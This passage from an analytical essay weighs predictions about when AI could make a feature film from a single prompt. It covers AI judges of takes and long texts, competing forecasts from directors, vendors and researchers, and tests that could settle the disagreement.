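The weaker judge gains as much from 50 takes as a perfect judge gains from seven. Even with 1,000 takes, the weaker judge gains less than a perfect judge does with 50. For a quality that the judge can't detect, such as whether a pause is funny, *r* is zero and extra takes don't improve the result.

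The best take of each shot may also not fit with the others. With 50 takes for each of ten shots, a scene has nearly 10¹⁷ possible versions. Human editors don't compare them all either, but they use their sense of what the scene is for to decide which ones to consider.

Judging a whole work is harder still. When Wan and Chen had an AI judge read complete stories by an early version of their system, the reported error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again at 100,000. It fell because the judge failed to list all the errors in long texts, not because the writing had improved. Wan and Chen solved this by having the judge read everything but report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words. An AI editor could check a film in the same way, comparing each scene with all the earlier ones, if it can see and hear well enough.

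AI may be able to learn some aspects of taste. Schrader says it already assesses scripts for studios better than the average human reader, according to Particle.news. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts preferred the AI's prose after it had further training on good books. That result is evidence that a model can learn an existing author's taste in sentences from examples, but weaker evidence that it could decide when a new kind of film is finished.

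### How much of the dispute is about words?

Restating each view for the three events removes much of the disagreement.

| View | Fully generated feature | One-prompt, studio-comparable film | Large audience or acclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Exists, and will soon look like studio work | Within a few years | Soon; Wood's deadline is January 2029 |
| Late | Exists, but still needs people to make it good | The 2030s or later | Could come first to a film that people write and direct |
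| Tool | Exists, as the work of directors with a new tool | Possible or not, it isn't what filmmakers need | Will go to films with a human point of view |

Nobody needs to dispute the second column any longer, although Schrader's prediction was arguably out of date when he made it. Wood's prediction depends on what counts as a "hit". Siegler, in *The "AI-Generated Hit Movie" Horror Story*, accepts that AI films are coming but doubts that they will be hits. Neither Schrader nor Wood said that AI would make the film alone.

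Valenzuela appears to hold two of the views, since he also expects consistent feature-length AI video soon. The two views are compatible if a person directs the film. Affleck also combines two views. He doubts that AI can make whole films, but expects it to take over the "expensive and burdensome" parts while relying on human artists, as BroBible quotes him. His example is shooting a North Pole scene without going there, according to TechRadar.

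People still have a factual disagreement about the third column, but it is narrower than their arguments suggest. Even the one-prompt market, where the odds were higher than the automated trader's, implied that the film was unlikely by early 2028.

The tool view is partly about values. Valenzuela says that asking filmmakers to judge AI video is like asking painters to judge photography, because they look for the virtues of the older medium. By contrast, many of the writers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* who learned that they had preferred AI prose decided that the worth of writing lies in its process and intention. Someone who values films for the same reasons can reject a one-prompt film without contradiction, however good it looks, but that judgment has no bearing on when such a film will exist.

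### Who is speaking?

Sellers have an interest in predicting early dates, but not always in predicting films made without filmmakers. Valenzuela's customers include studios and professional filmmakers, who would be less receptive to a forecast that they will be unnecessary. Strange quotes Wood as saying that AI will lower the cost of making content, which would benefit the streaming platform he runs. Musk's promises advertise his own product.

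Film workers have jobs and reputations at stake. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) notes that Nolan is president of the Directors Guild of America. A directors' union could hardly welcome a system that replaces its members. *Travis Knight refuses to embrace AI in film 'at all'* reports another director's view that computers can't supplant artists. In *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), Cameron describes AI's output as human art and experience "put into a blender".

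Directors don't all agree about AI. *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies* (Dunn, 2026) contrasts Nolan's scepticism with George Lucas's description of AI as "progress". Directors know what makes their work difficult, but they have no special knowledge of how fast language models will improve, so their views are more useful for judging which abilities a film needs than for predicting the date.

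AI researchers disagree too. In December 2024 the critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists the tasks, which include writing "Oscar-caliber screenplays" with little or no human involvement. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus, the sceptic, an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). That figure is almost two years old, and it covers the whole list, which also includes scientific discoveries and large computer programs, so it isn't a forecast about screenplays specifically.

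Comparing the groups properly would require asking them all the same question. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* draws on interviews with more than 20 people, including studio executives, talent agents, AI innovators and academics, but the interviews were about AI's effects on the industry in general. A 2023 survey by Variety and YouGov covered only entertainment workers, and the big surveys of AI researchers asked about songs and novels. None of these shows whether directors expect a one-prompt film later than AI researchers do.

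### What would change each view?

People who hold the early view expect better agents to fix what went wrong in the hobbyist's Hodgson film. To test this, someone could adapt the same novel with the best public models at the end of 2027, using the same small amount of human help, and show the result to people who haven't seen the first film. If the shots looked much better but viewers still couldn't follow the story, that would be evidence against the early view.

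The late view would look much weaker if a system made 30-minute dramas from single prompts and ordinary viewers rated them as highly as professional television episodes. The test should use prompts that the developers hadn't seen and include every film the system produced, since one good result could be luck or hidden selection. Half an hour is shorter than a feature but long enough to require acting, rhythm and a plot that develops.

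The most revealing test of the tool view would be to give a professional editor all the footage behind an AI's finished film and ask for a better cut. If audiences who didn't know which cut was which preferred the editor's, people would still be adding something viewers can see. If audiences repeatedly preferred the AI's cut, filmmakers might still want to direct, but audiences would have less need for them.
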